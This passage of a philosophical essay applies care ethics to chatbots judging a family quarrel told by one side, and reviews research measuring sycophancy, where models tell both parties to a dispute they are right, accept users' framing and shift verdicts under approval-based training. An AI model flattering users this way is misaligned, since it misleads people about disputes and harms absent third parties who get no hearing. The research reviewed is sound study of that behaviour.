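Premise 1 is a fair description of Noddings's early work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she pictured obligations as concentric circles around the carer, and thought them strongest towards people capable of a reciprocal relationship. She recognised a weaker obligation to distant people if there was no hope of completing the care. Maya's brother can't respond to a conversation he doesn't know about, so on this view the chatbot would owe him less, even though his inability to respond is also why it is likely to misjudge him.

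Noddings described chains that connect people outside the circles to people inside them. A daughter's fiancé may be a stranger to her mother, but the mother is ready to care for him because he matters to her daughter. Maya's brother is connected to the chatbot through Maya in the same way. His life is closely tied to hers, so an adviser who cares how her life goes has a reason to care how he is doing.

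This reply works well for siblings but less well for other people. If Maya had been complaining about a bus driver, there would be hardly any chain to follow. The chain would also weaken if she stopped loving her brother, but he would still deserve an equally fair verdict.

Noddings later revised her position in *Starting at Home* (2002), accepting a stronger obligation to care about distant people. She treated *caring-about*, concern for people one can't look after in person, as a motive for seeking justice, but still thought that nobody can care for everyone directly. That makes sense for human beings, whose time and energy are limited. A chatbot can talk to a great many people at once, and being patient with one doesn't leave it with less patience for the next. Its main limit is that it hears from only one side, which is a reason to be less certain about the brother but not to think that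 he matters less.

Another reply draws on Held's idea of care as the wider framework for justice. On this account, justice is a minimum that caring relationships shouldn't fall below, since a family can be affectionate and still leave all the washing-up to one daughter. A chatbot could therefore show Maya any amount of warmth, provided it was fair to her brother.

Kohlberg might say that this was his view all along, but Held thinks care is more basic, since nobody survives to demand justice without first having been cared for. Flanagan and Jackson quote Annette Baier's related point that theories of justice have to "take out a loan" on the love of parents, because a just society needs someone to bring up the next generation. This is a good argument that justice depends on care, but it doesn't determine which should prevail when a judge feels sympathy for one side and the facts favour the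 other. Held's minimum answers that question by giving fairness priority in the verdict.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *The Core of Care Ethics* (2015) that responsibilities come from dependency rather than closeness. Roughly, a person acquires a responsibility towards someone who has an important unmet interest if she is well placed to meet it without an unreasonable burden. If so, Maya's father has the most pressing claim, because he depends on others for nearly everything and has the smallest part in the conversation. Her brother also depends on the chatbot in a limited way, because it may influence what Maya says to him next and he cannot give his side.

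Collins's version of care ethics makes premise 1 false and answers much of Card's complaint, because people can depend on someone who has never met them. But care ethicists wanted to explain why a particular father matters to a particular daughter, and dependency alone doesn't explain why Maya owes her father more than a paid carer with the same skills does. A chatbot has no father, so this weakness matters less when the theory guides a machine.

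### Is a conversation a relationship?

Even if care does favour people who are near, the user is near the system only in the way that the customer at the front of a queue is near the clerk. Philosophers who defend partiality usually mean a more substantial kind of closeness.

Samuel Scheffler argued in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997) that special responsibilities arise from relationships that people have reason to value for their own sake, not just for their benefits. Niko Kolodny puts more emphasis on history, arguing that two friends have reasons to favour each other because each has often shown concern for the other in the past. Either account explains why Maya's aunt may do things for Maya that she wouldn't do for a neighbour.

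Neither gives a chatbot much reason to do the same after twenty minutes. The case is harder when a system remembers earlier conversations and a user has confided in it every evening for a year. They then have a history, but it isn't the kind Kolodny describes if the system has never been concerned about her. The concern would also have to be mutual, so Lott and Hasselberger's objection to friendship with software applies. The user may reasonably value these conversations for their own sake, but that doesn't show that the system has acquired a duty to favour her over somebody else.

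Even a real relationship wouldn't be enough to show that the judge may favour the person who asks. Scheffler takes seriously what he calls the *distributive objection*, that special responsibilities can be unfair to outsiders. People in a relationship already enjoy its benefits, and these responsibilities also give them extra claims on each other's help. If Maya has a devoted chatbot and her brother doesn't, favouring her because of the friendship would add to an advantage she already has over him.

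The chatbot's connection with Maya is more like a professional relationship. Carse mentions doctors, nurses and teachers as people with special duties that an impartial standpoint can justify. A solicitor likewise owes her client time, confidentiality and effort that she doesn't owe the other side. But if the client asks whether he has a case, loyalty requires her to tell him when he hasn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality helps to explain how this is possible. Someone can be impartial in one respect and not in others. A woman who picks an accountant on her friends' recommendation may still be impartial with respect to the candidates' age, sex and school. Similarly, a solicitor can favour her client by working on his problems rather than other people's, and still be impartial in what she believes about them. Premise 2 is true if it means that the user has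 a claim to the system's help, but it doesn't follow that the system owes her its agreement.

### Believing the best of Maya

Care arguably can't be divided so neatly. Simon Keller, in *Friendship and Belief* (2004), and Sarah Stroud, in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), argue that friendship affects what people ought to believe as well as what they ought to do. In one of Keller's examples, a man's friend is about to give a poetry reading at a café where the poetry is usually bad. Keller thinks a good friend will go expecting her poems to be better than the evidence suggests.

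Stroud describes how friendship affects what we believe about our friends. Suppose an old friend of Maya's hears that Maya has walked out on her sick father. A stranger might just believe it. The friend asks who said so and whether they have a grudge. She looks for an innocent explanation, and if she has to accept the story, she finds a kinder way of describing it. She ends up believing something different from the stranger, though both heard the same report. Stroud thinks that being a good friend partly consists in doing this, and that friendship may therefore conflict with the ordinary standards for forming beliefs.

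If caring for someone always worked this way, step 3 would be much better supported. Caring about Maya's interests would bias a system in favour of her account and so cause it to misjudge her brother.

An obvious reply is that a caring friend tells hard truths. If Maya is about to lose her brother over a misunderstanding, someone who cares about her will want her to know, and must recognise the mistake before warning her about it. (A friend can overdo this and start to assume they always know what is best for Maya.) Stroud can answer that friends do tell each other hard truths, but only after they have tried every other explanation. By then, Maya may already have sent the message. The original reply shows that care limits partial belief, but not that care removes it.

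A better reply is that some of the friend's apparent bias rests on evidence. She has watched Maya look after people for twenty years, and if Maya has always been patient, a good explanation for what she did is more likely. A chatbot that has read only four paragraphs has no such evidence. If it gives Maya the same benefit of the doubt, it reaches the friend's conclusion without the knowledge that made it reasonable.

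A judge can also search for innocent explanations for both sides. The chatbot could look for a kinder description of Maya's decision, and then of her brother's absences. In Murdoch's story of the mother-in-law, M, the absent D benefits from loving attention, and an adviser who had simply believed the best of M would have confirmed her low opinion of D. The attention Murdoch admired therefore doesn't depend on the other person being present, and it often means thinking better of someone who is absent.

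These replies defeat step 3 as a logical claim, because caring for the user doesn't entail believing her. It is still plausible that a system built to be supportive will tend to believe her, since chatbots are known to tend to agree with their users. Bartky's wives weren't following a theory of friendship either, and most of them were presumably just being nice.

### The same verdict for both

Premise 4 seems obviously true, but a simple model shows more exactly what goes wrong when a system breaks it. Suppose that stopping would benefit Maya by an amount *m* and cost her brother an amount *b*, and leave their father out of it for now. The system multiplies the interests of whoever is asking by *w*, which is greater than 1. If Maya asks, the system approves of her stopping when

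*wm* > *b*

If her brother asks, it approves when

*m* > *wb*

If *m* is 5, *b* is 6 and *w* is 1.5, the system tells Maya that she was right, since 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 is more than 6. It tells her brother that she was wrong, since 5 is less than 1.5 × 6 = 9. An impartial system, with *w* equal to 1, would tell both of them that she was wrong.

In general, the two get contradictory answers whenever *b*/*m* is between 1/*w* and *w*, which here is about 0.67 to 1.5. Nobody can really measure a family quarrel this way, but the model suggests that modest favouritism is harmless when one side has far more at stake and changes the answer when the case is close. People are also most likely to want a second opinion in close cases.

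Someone might defend the favouritism at Barry's second level. Perhaps everyone could agree to a rule that chatbots take the side of whoever is asking, as they agree to let lawyers take sides. Each of us would sometimes lose and sometimes gain by it.

The comparison with lawyers fails because a court also has a judge who hears both lawyers, whereas no one hears both chatbots. If Maya and her brother each consult one and are each told they are right, they will be further apart than when they started. A rule that favours the person who asks would also disadvantage some people every time. Maya's father will never ask a chatbot to settle anything, so chatbots will only ever have other people's descriptions of him. He could reasonably reject a rule that benefits only the people who ask.

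Advice about what to do next, however, should depend on who is asking, because Maya and her brother have different options and know different things. She might do well to ring him before the weekend, and he might do well to ask what the last few months have been like for her. Both pieces of advice are compatible with the same view of who has wronged whom. So premise 4 is true of verdicts about what has already happened, but not of everything a judging system says.

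### Where favour is permissible

How much a system may favour Maya depends on which job it is doing for her.

As her adviser, the chatbot can spend the whole conversation on her troubles. It can ask how she is before it asks about anyone else, and look for arrangements that suit her, such as a day centre near her office. If she has a right to stop, it can help her stop with less guilt. But it can't judge her by a gentler standard than it applies to her brother. If it thinks exhaustion excuses her for giving no notice, it should think losing a job might excuse him for something similar. It can check this by imagining that the brother had written in with the same facts and asking whether its verdict would change.

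A delegate has more room for favouritism. If Maya has the system negotiate a new arrangement by email, it can ask for the division of work she would like best without revealing that she would settle for less. This is fair because her brother can refuse or make a counter-offer, which he couldn't do while she was talking to her adviser. But the system may not lie to him on her behalf, since she has no right to lie to him herself and can't pass on a permission she doesn't have. Nor should it bargain over whether their father gets his meals, because he isn't a party to the negotiation and can't make a counter-offer.

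A system arbitrating between Maya and her brother may not favour her at all. It shouldn't matter that she opened the account or wrote the first message. If the system has been her confidant for a year and her brother joined this afternoon, it is like a parent judging a competition her own child has entered. It should at least tell him about its history with Maya, and it would be better for them to start afresh with a system that remembers neither of them.

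Care still matters in arbitration. The brother may be ashamed of losing his job and answer every question briefly, while Maya writes fluently and at length. If the arbiter treated them identically, the record would consist mostly of her account. An attentive arbiter would ask him more questions and give him more time. This is extra effort for one person, but its purpose is to give both accounts a proper hearing.

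| Role | Permissible | Not permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Concentrating on Maya's troubles and looking for options that suit her | Excusing in her what it would condemn in her brother |
| Delegate | Asking for the arrangement she prefers and keeping her fallback position private | Deceiving her brother, or trading away care that her father needs |
| Arbiter | Extra help for whoever finds it harder to explain himself | Any weight for who asked first, who pays or who has a history with the system |

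In practice the roles of adviser and arbiter overlap. Maya asks her adviser, a chatbot, whether she was wrong, gets a sympathetic answer and forwards it to her brother as proof that she is in the right. He now has a ruling against him from an arbiter that he never agreed to and that never heard from him. The chatbot can't prevent this, but it can say that its opinion depends on Maya's account and state plainly what it doesn't know about him. It would also do well to assume that her brother will read anything it says about right and wrong.

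## How chatbots judge a dispute told by one side

A chatbot that tells Maya she was right to stop may be correct. Her brother could check by describing the same quarrel to it himself. If it tells him he was right too, its verdict depended on who told the story. Researchers have run this test on more than a thousand quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

Researchers are looking for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user beyond what the case supports. It is easy to spot when a model agrees with a user that Nice is the capital of France, but harder in a family quarrel, where no one can look up the right answer.

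### The same quarrel from both sides

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for "social sycophancy", in which a model protects the user's self-image. One person asked whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend that they were broke. GPT-4o said it wasn't, and attributed the pretence to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Part of the benchmark compares models' replies with people's replies to the same message. A grader (also GPT-4o) marks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, whether it hedges, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the situation. For each of these behaviours, the score over *n* messages is

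*S* = (1/*n*) Σ (*mᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

where *mᵢ* is 1 if the model's reply to message *i* shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and *hᵢ* is the same for the human reply. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%. Models accepted the user's framing in 88%, people in 60%. This doesn't show bias by itself, since many people who ask for advice could do with some kindness.

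In a more revealing test, a model judges the same dispute as told by each side. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the point of view of the person at fault. The model must answer each version with "wrong" or "not wrong". In one original post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who told her she knew nothing. In the rewrite, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both women, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared the daughter and blamed the mother.

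On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%. Five of the seven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did so in more than 60%. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' framing in 76% of pairs, and even Claude did so in 59%.

The test is clever because it doesn't assume that Reddit's moral judgements are right. A model could reach a different verdict from the forum in every dispute and still score zero, as long as it sided with only one party each time.

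However, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project by Wang, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the mother said, a chatbot may be right to clear her based on the story it was given.

Another problem with the both-sides test is that it allows only two verdicts. A model that judges neither woman to have done anything very bad can only indicate this by clearing both. In their study of how wording changes verdicts, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva offered models the forum's five labels, including one for when everyone is at fault and one for when nobody is.

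A low score doesn't prove that a model is fair, either, because a model that condemned everybody would score a perfect zero. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, tested models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the two best performers in the later both-sides test, condemned 47% of the people the forum had cleared, so some of its apparent impartiality may be harshness.

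### How often both sides must win

The share of narrators a model sides with limits how fair it can be, even if no one has tested the model on both sides of the same quarrel. Suppose 100 quarrels are each told twice, once from each side, and the model sides with the narrator in 80% of the 200 tellings. The 40 verdicts against the narrator can come from at most 40 different quarrels, so in at least 60 quarrels the model tells both parties they are right.

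In general, if the model sides with the narrator in a share *q* of tellings, the share of quarrels in which both sides win is at least

2*q* − 1

The share of double wins can be as high as *q*, if the 40 adverse verdicts fall in pairs on the same 20 quarrels. A judge who backs exactly one side in every quarrel has a *q* of 0.5, and the formula then gives zero. If *q* is above 0.5, there must be some double wins.

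In 48% of the benchmark's quarrels, the average model sided with whichever party told the story, which means it sided with between 48% and 74% of narrators overall. The lower half of that range looks balanced, so someone who saw only the overall share of users a chatbot agreed with could easily miss the problem.

The figures for GPT-4o show what this means for one user. In the earlier version of the benchmark, it cleared 95% of the people the forum had cleared, but also 52% of those it had blamed. If half of all users are in the wrong by the forum's standards, the chance that a user whom GPT-4o clears is really in the right is

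0.95 / (0.95 + 0.52) ≈ 65%

which is not much better than the 50% she started with. If it tells her she was wrong, the chance that she was is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.05), or about 91%. So Maya should take criticism from a chatbot like this seriously and put much less weight on its approval.

### Newer models and the websites people use

Most researchers test models through the *API*, the programming interface for developers. Maya would use a chat website, where the company may add hidden instructions. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the both-sides test on four models through both the API and chat websites in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the benchmark's pairs. The last column of the table shows the calculation above applied to their results.

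| Model | Both narrators cleared, API | Both narrators cleared, website | Possible share of narrators cleared on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% | 21–60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% | 38–69% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% | 45–72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% | 43–72% |

For three of the four chatbots, the website version was roughly twice as likely as the API version to tell both sides they were right. Klem and Peters can't say which feature of the websites causes this. They suspect that the websites instruct the models to be warm and supportive, since other research has found that making models warmer can make them more sycophantic.

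DeepSeek went sharply the other way. Klem and Peters suggest that its website may reflect the greater weight that Chinese culture gives to social harmony. This seems doubtful, because DeepSeek's API gave the most inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers also looked at 1,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing in about 93% of replies on its website and 63% through the API. These percentages are probably too high. Among replies on which two human raters agreed, the raters found accepted framing in 30% and the GPT-4o grader found it in 52%. The both-sides test doesn't have this weakness because it counts the models' own verdicts.

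Results through the API show little sign of progress. GPT-5 cleared both sides in 22% of pairs in the original benchmark, and ChatGPT-5.3 did so in 20%. Claude rose from 15% to 22%, and Gemini fell from 15% to 11%. These comparisons are rough because they use different samples of the same quarrels. OpenAI was also already replacing ChatGPT-5.3 as its default while Klem and Peters were collecting their data.

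### Does it matter who the quarrel is with?

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked seven models to assign blame in more than 10,000 posts from the same forum. Each model was fairly consistent with itself, but the models often disagreed with one another. They would have agreed nearly every time if they had all simply backed the narrator, so they must also differ in what they count as wrong.

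The other person's relation to the narrator also seems to affect the models' verdicts. In the earlier version of their benchmark, Cheng and colleagues looked at posts whose authors the forum had blamed. Models were more likely than average to blame the author if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the author if it mentioned a husband, boyfriend or mother. Husbands and wives are equally close relations, so this looks like gender bias rather than a view about what people owe their families.

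There is little evidence on whether models weigh family against strangers as people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses invented cases to compare what models call right, what they predict people would do, and what they decide themselves. It warns against training models to converge on a single answer, because this could suppress the tradeoffs between relationships and other values that responsible moral reasoning requires. A care ethicist would agree, but a model that allowed for such tradeoffs would still have to make the same ones for Maya and for her brother.

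Forum posts are also an unusual sample of what people ask chatbots. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, analysed hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Claude strongly supported the values the user expressed in about 28% of conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3%. The gap could mean that Claude sides with users too readily, but the 28% also includes cases like helping a user who values clear writing to write clearly. The study had no account from the other side to compare with the user's, so it can't show how much of the support was undeserved.

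### What agreement does to the person who asked

A biased verdict would do little harm if people ignored it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether such verdicts influence people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, in which most people had blamed the narrator. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either agreeable or critical.

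Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings differed between those who got agreement and those who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
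| Imagined quarrel, reply attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Of the participants who got a reply agreeing with them, half apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who got a critical reply. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author made a significant difference to these effects. People trusted a reply less if they thought AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

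These are large effects for a single conversation, though they concern what people say they intend to do. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether agreement made people stubborn or criticism made them sorry. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

More apologies may not always be better, either. According to the 2025 preprint of the article, the live chats deliberately used ambiguous conflicts, so the critical chatbot may have criticised some people who had done nothing wrong. It hadn't heard the other side either. Gilligan would recognise the danger of an adviser that teaches people to put themselves last. If Maya has done most of the work for two years, she may not owe anybody an apology.

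In an exploratory analysis, the agreeing replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. This finding is smaller, but it should worry care ethicists more, because it suggests that agreement works partly by drawing attention away from the absent person. A reply could be kind to Maya and support her decision while still considering the other person.

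### Three reasons to side with the narrator

A chatbot could side with Maya because its makers trained it to please users, because hers is the only account it has, or because somebody decided it should be loyal to her. All three would lead it to clear both her and her brother, so the both-sides test doesn't show which one is the cause.

The usual explanation for why chatbots side with the user is that they are trained on people's approval. ELEPHANT examined the ratings that developers train on, in which people choose between two replies, for 1,445 requests for advice. The preferred replies validated the user in 38% of cases and the rejected ones in 33%. The preferred replies also hedged slightly more often, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

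A five-point gap is small, but training can exaggerate a small preference. Participants in the *Science* experiments also rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. User approval therefore plausibly explains why chatbots are warm. It is a less convincing explanation for why they accept one-sided stories, because the preference data showed no preference for that.

Hearing only one account could explain it better. Maya's description of the quarrel will include her reasons and omit some of her brother's, even if she tries to be fair. A judge who doesn't want to please her could still be misled. Bartky similarly thought that comforting a man meant seeing his day as he saw it.

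One of ELEPHANT's experiments helps separate these two explanations. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the models were judging someone else's behaviour rather than the user's. If the models' validation came mainly from a tendency to please the user, this change should have reduced it sharply, and it did. GPT-4o went from validating both narrators in 69% of pairs to 29%, and a large Llama model went from 57% to 4%.

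The verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and the Llama model did so in 68%, up from 67%. So the models expressed much less sympathy for the narrators but still accepted their accounts. This suggests that the one-sided story causes much of the problem, but doesn't prove it, since a model that has learned to please users might favour the main character of any story.

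Deliberate loyalty is harder to detect from test results, because a verdict doesn't show whether developers intended it. The rules they write for their models are better evidence of intent. Verdicts differ between the websites and the APIs, so something other than the model's basic training affects them, but it could be an instruction to be friendly rather than to take sides.

Care ethics has no reason to endorse training for approval, as explained below. Nobody is at fault when a chatbot hears only one account, but an attentive judge would notice this, ask about the brother and keep any opinion of him tentative. Loyalty has some support in Noddings's early work, but a chatbot can be loyal by giving Maya its time and effort and still tell her she was wrong.

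### Why approval is not responsiveness

A developer might reply that training on approval is the responsiveness Tronto asked for, since users rate replies, for example with a thumbs-up button, and the company uses the ratings to correct the model.

A rating can miss what a person needs, as the example of the old man on the third floor shows. If his neighbour had asked him to rate her cooking, he might well have given it five stars out of politeness, and she could not have learned from the rating that he wanted help with the stairs.

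Users also rate advice before they know whether it helped. Maya can say straight away whether a reply was comforting, but not whether it helped her, because she hasn't spoken to her brother yet. The *Science* participants preferred the reply that left them less willing to mend the relationship, and were 13% more willing to go back to the chatbot that gave it. Some described chatbots that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". If Maya came back a week later and said that her brother had stopped answering her calls, she would give the chatbot much better information about its advice than her rating did.

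Carers and chatbots also use responses differently. The neighbour used the untouched meals as a clue. In training, approval becomes the target, so a model can improve its score either by meeting users' needs or just by learning what they like to hear. The correction also comes from thousands of other people's ratings and changes the model for everyone, rather than correcting a mistake about Maya in particular.

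When a woman asks a chatbot about a dispute with her brother, the reply may affect him as much as it affects her, but he never sees it, can't rate it, and isn't asked about it. A company that took responsiveness seriously would want to know how its chatbot's advice turned out for the people in its users' stories. Finding out would be hard without prying, which may be one reason nobody seems to do it.

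User approval is still some evidence that care has gone well, so developers have reason to consider it. A company that ignored its ratings and trained its chatbot to tell everyone hard truths would be guilty of the paternalism that Tronto warned against.

### What happens when researchers try to fix it

The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot to be tougher. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to each post asking for direct advice, even if critical. This was the most effective of the six remedies they tried on forum posts, but it had a cost:

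| Model | Cleared, though the forum blamed them: before → after | Blamed, though the forum cleared them: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% |
| Mistral-24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% |

Every model let fewer wrongdoers off and blamed more innocent people. The first three made slightly fewer mistakes overall, but Llama-4-Scout made more and blamed nearly everyone. None of the remedies helped Claude or Gemini. Asking for criticism mostly makes a model more critical rather than better at telling who deserves it.

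Telling models to hold back "when it is appropriate" didn't work much better in the later version. The models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every message or to hardly any. GPT-4o became even more validating towards people the forum had blamed, although the instruction was to validate them less.

Asking older models to reason step by step before answering made most of them worse, but Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, did better than the ordinary model DeepSeek V3. R1 still told both parties they were right in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for V3.

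Retraining can do more. ELEPHANT trained models on everyday dilemmas to favour a particular value, such as honesty or trust. The best model, trained to value responsibility, cleared both sides in 23% of pairs. But it could only answer yes or no, so it would make a poor adviser. Some others appeared to reach 0% only because they gave no verdict on most of the posts.

Under care ethics, the first remedy would be to ask for the absent party's view. The closest remedy anyone has tested is instructing the model to generate two opposite perspectives. On posts whose writers the forum had blamed, this instruction reduced the rate at which GPT-4o accepted the user's framing from 34 percentage points above the human rate to 16 points above it. On general requests for advice, the rate fell from 34 points above the human rate to 9 points below it. Cheng and colleagues add that users may not want two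 opposing perspectives on something painful.

The results are encouraging, but the second perspective still comes from one person's story. A chatbot that wrote out the brother's side of Maya's quarrel would have to guess, and would be unlikely to guess that he had lost his job. ELEPHANT suggests that future work could study follow-up questions, and notes that asking them every time would be tiresome.

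Maya can run the both-sides test by opening a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her brother would. If the chatbot sides with him too, she has little reason to trust its first answer.

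## The charge that care reduces the other person to oneself

To describe the quarrel as her brother would, Maya has to imagine being him, but she may only imagine herself without a job. This would be an example of *reduction of difference*, which means treating another person as more like oneself than they are, or members of a group as more like oneself or each other than they are. Some critics of care ethics think carers make this mistake all the time, and that the theory encourages it by telling them to trust their sense of what other people need.

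The charge takes three forms, and a good reply to one may not work against another. A carer may project her own needs onto the person she cares for. A theorist may write about "women" or "carers" as if they were all alike. A powerful group may describe its rule over other people as care for them.

### Receiving another person

Noddings designed her account of engrossment to avoid the danger of projection. In a chapter of *Caring* reprinted in Aiken's *Feminist Ethics*, she quotes a dictionary definition of empathy as the power to project one's personality into something, and rejects it as a description of caring. "I do not project," she writes, "I receive the other into myself."

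She gives the example of a lunch with a colleague she has never thought much of. He tells her how he was treated in the wartime navy and how that led him to become a teacher. She knows she would have behaved differently in his place, but that doesn't matter to her, because she is feeling what he says he felt. Her opinion of his work stays the same, but she will never again be completely without regard for him.

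Noddings avoids turning her colleague into a copy of herself here, largely because he spoke for himself unusually clearly. Her other main example is a crying baby, who can't do that. She says a mother shares the baby's feeling that something is wrong, then watches for signs such as a drawn-up knee, rather than asking how she herself would feel if she were soaking wet. This works fairly well because babies have few needs and soon let their mothers know when a guess is wrong. But an adult may be upset for a reason that would never have occurred to his carer.

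Noddings asks how a carer can know that she is really receiving the other person, and admits that her whole programme depends on the answer. She says receiving someone isn't a claim to knowledge. Someone with a sudden pain in her mouth may call it toothache and later decide it was neuralgia, but she wasn't wrong that it hurt. Likewise, a carer can be mistaken when she assesses a feeling, but not in the feeling itself.

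Comparing a carer's feeling to pain concedes too much. Pain belongs to the person who feels it, while a carer's feeling is supposed to be somebody else's. She can be certain that she feels distress and still be wrong that he does. She will also act on her assessment, so her certainty about her own feeling does not protect him if she is wrong about his.

Another passage shows how projection can return. Noddings imagines a mother considering how to punish a criminal, who may begin by thinking, "What if this were my child?" The mother then asks about him and his victims, which is a good way to find out who he is. But with her first question, she gives a stranger a claim on her by imagining him as someone she already loves. She may be lenient because of qualities her son has and the criminal doesn't.

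### Mothers, children and paternalism

The philosopher Sarah Hoagland objected in 1990 to Noddings's use of the mother and child as a model for caring. Mazzocco's *Reading Summary* gives her main points. Hoagland says people are meant to outgrow relationships like those between mother and child, teacher and student, or therapist and client, so these are poor models for morality in general. She also thinks a difference in power, rather than ability, makes a relationship unequal. For example, a woman who can't walk needn't be her helper's inferior, but she is in his power if he decides when she goes out.

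A mother has to interpret her baby's needs because the baby can't explain them. If she is the model for all carers, they may also interpret the needs of people who could speak for themselves. This leads to the paternalism that Tronto warned against.

Paternalism and projection are different mistakes. A daughter who hides her father's cigarettes may know exactly how much he wants one, but she doesn't think his wish settles the matter. A neighbour who cooks for an old man without knowing what he wants would respect his wishes if she knew them. Asking him is enough to correct the neighbour's mistake, but the daughter would also have to be willing to accept her father's decision when she disagrees with it.

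Noddings replied to her critics in *A Response* (1990) that caring is an attribute of a relationship, not a virtue that makes endless demands on one party, and that she expects everyone, not only women, to act as carers. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that her ethics exploits carers. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the people they look after, because two people can willingly take part in a relationship while one of them decides what the other needs.

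Tronto answers the charge better with her idea of responsiveness, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as considering other people's position as they see it and recognising that care can become abusive. In *Moral Boundaries*, she distinguishes responsiveness from putting oneself in other people's position, which presumes that they are like oneself. Her warning about paternalism applies even to conscientious carers, and perhaps especially to experienced ones, who have the most reason to think they know best.

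### Asking instead of imagining

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that carers and moral theorists rely too much on imagination. Young (1997), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person's standpoint depends on her life history and her position in society.
2. Nobody can set aside her own history and position and take on another person's.
3. Someone who imagines herself in another's place therefore brings her own fears and assumptions with her.
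4. If she is the more privileged of the two, those assumptions are likely to misrepresent the other person without her noticing.

Respect for other people requires asking about their lives and listening without assuming one already knows the answer. Young calls this relationship *asymmetrical reciprocity*. It is reciprocal because each person owes the other respect, and asymmetrical because they can't change places.

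One of Young's examples is a telephone survey carried out in Oregon while the state was deciding which treatments its public health programme would cover. Interviewers asked people to imagine being blind or using a wheelchair, and many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead. Most people who live with these disabilities don't feel that way. Young thinks the respondents were projecting their own fears onto disabled people.

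Experiments support a view close to hers. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), the psychologists Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley describe 25 experiments in which people tried to work out what others thought, felt or liked. Telling participants to put themselves in the other person's place didn't make them more accurate overall, though it sometimes made them more confident. Getting new information by talking to the person did improve their accuracy.

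But imagination can still be useful even if Young's second premise is true. A listener who hears "I felt humiliated" has to draw on her own experience to understand it. Huntington's *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* argues that recognising another person takes both symmetry and asymmetry, and this seems right. The listener can use her imagination to work out what to ask, as long as she accepts the other person's answer when it contradicts what she imagined.

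Young describes the right attitude to other people in terms of wonder and gifts. La Caze (2020), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, raises a different problem by arguing that self-respect complicates this account. For example, a woman who listened to her brother with nothing but wonder might not object when he described her unfairly.

### Which women?

Noddings's chapter also contains good examples of the second form of the charge, that care ethicists treat all members of a group as alike. She discusses the story of Abraham, who was ready to kill his son Isaac because God told him to. She suspects that no woman could have written Genesis, though she adds that perhaps she should speak only for herself. She later declares that everything built on this impulse to sacrifice is "anathema to woman".

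In *Inessential Woman* (1988), the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman argues that feminist theorists often described white middle-class women as if they were describing women in general. They could do this because they thought of gender, race and class as separable, like plastic beads that a child can pop apart, with the "woman" bead the same in every woman. Spelman denies that these parts of a person's identity can be separated. In 1950s Alabama, for example, a white housewife and her Black maid were both women, but what that meant for each of them depended partly on her relationship to the other.

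Spelman also describes *boomerang perception*, in which someone looks at another person and comes straight back to herself. When she was a white child in the United States, well-meaning adults taught her that Black people were just like her, but never that she was just like Black people. The comparison made white people the standard.

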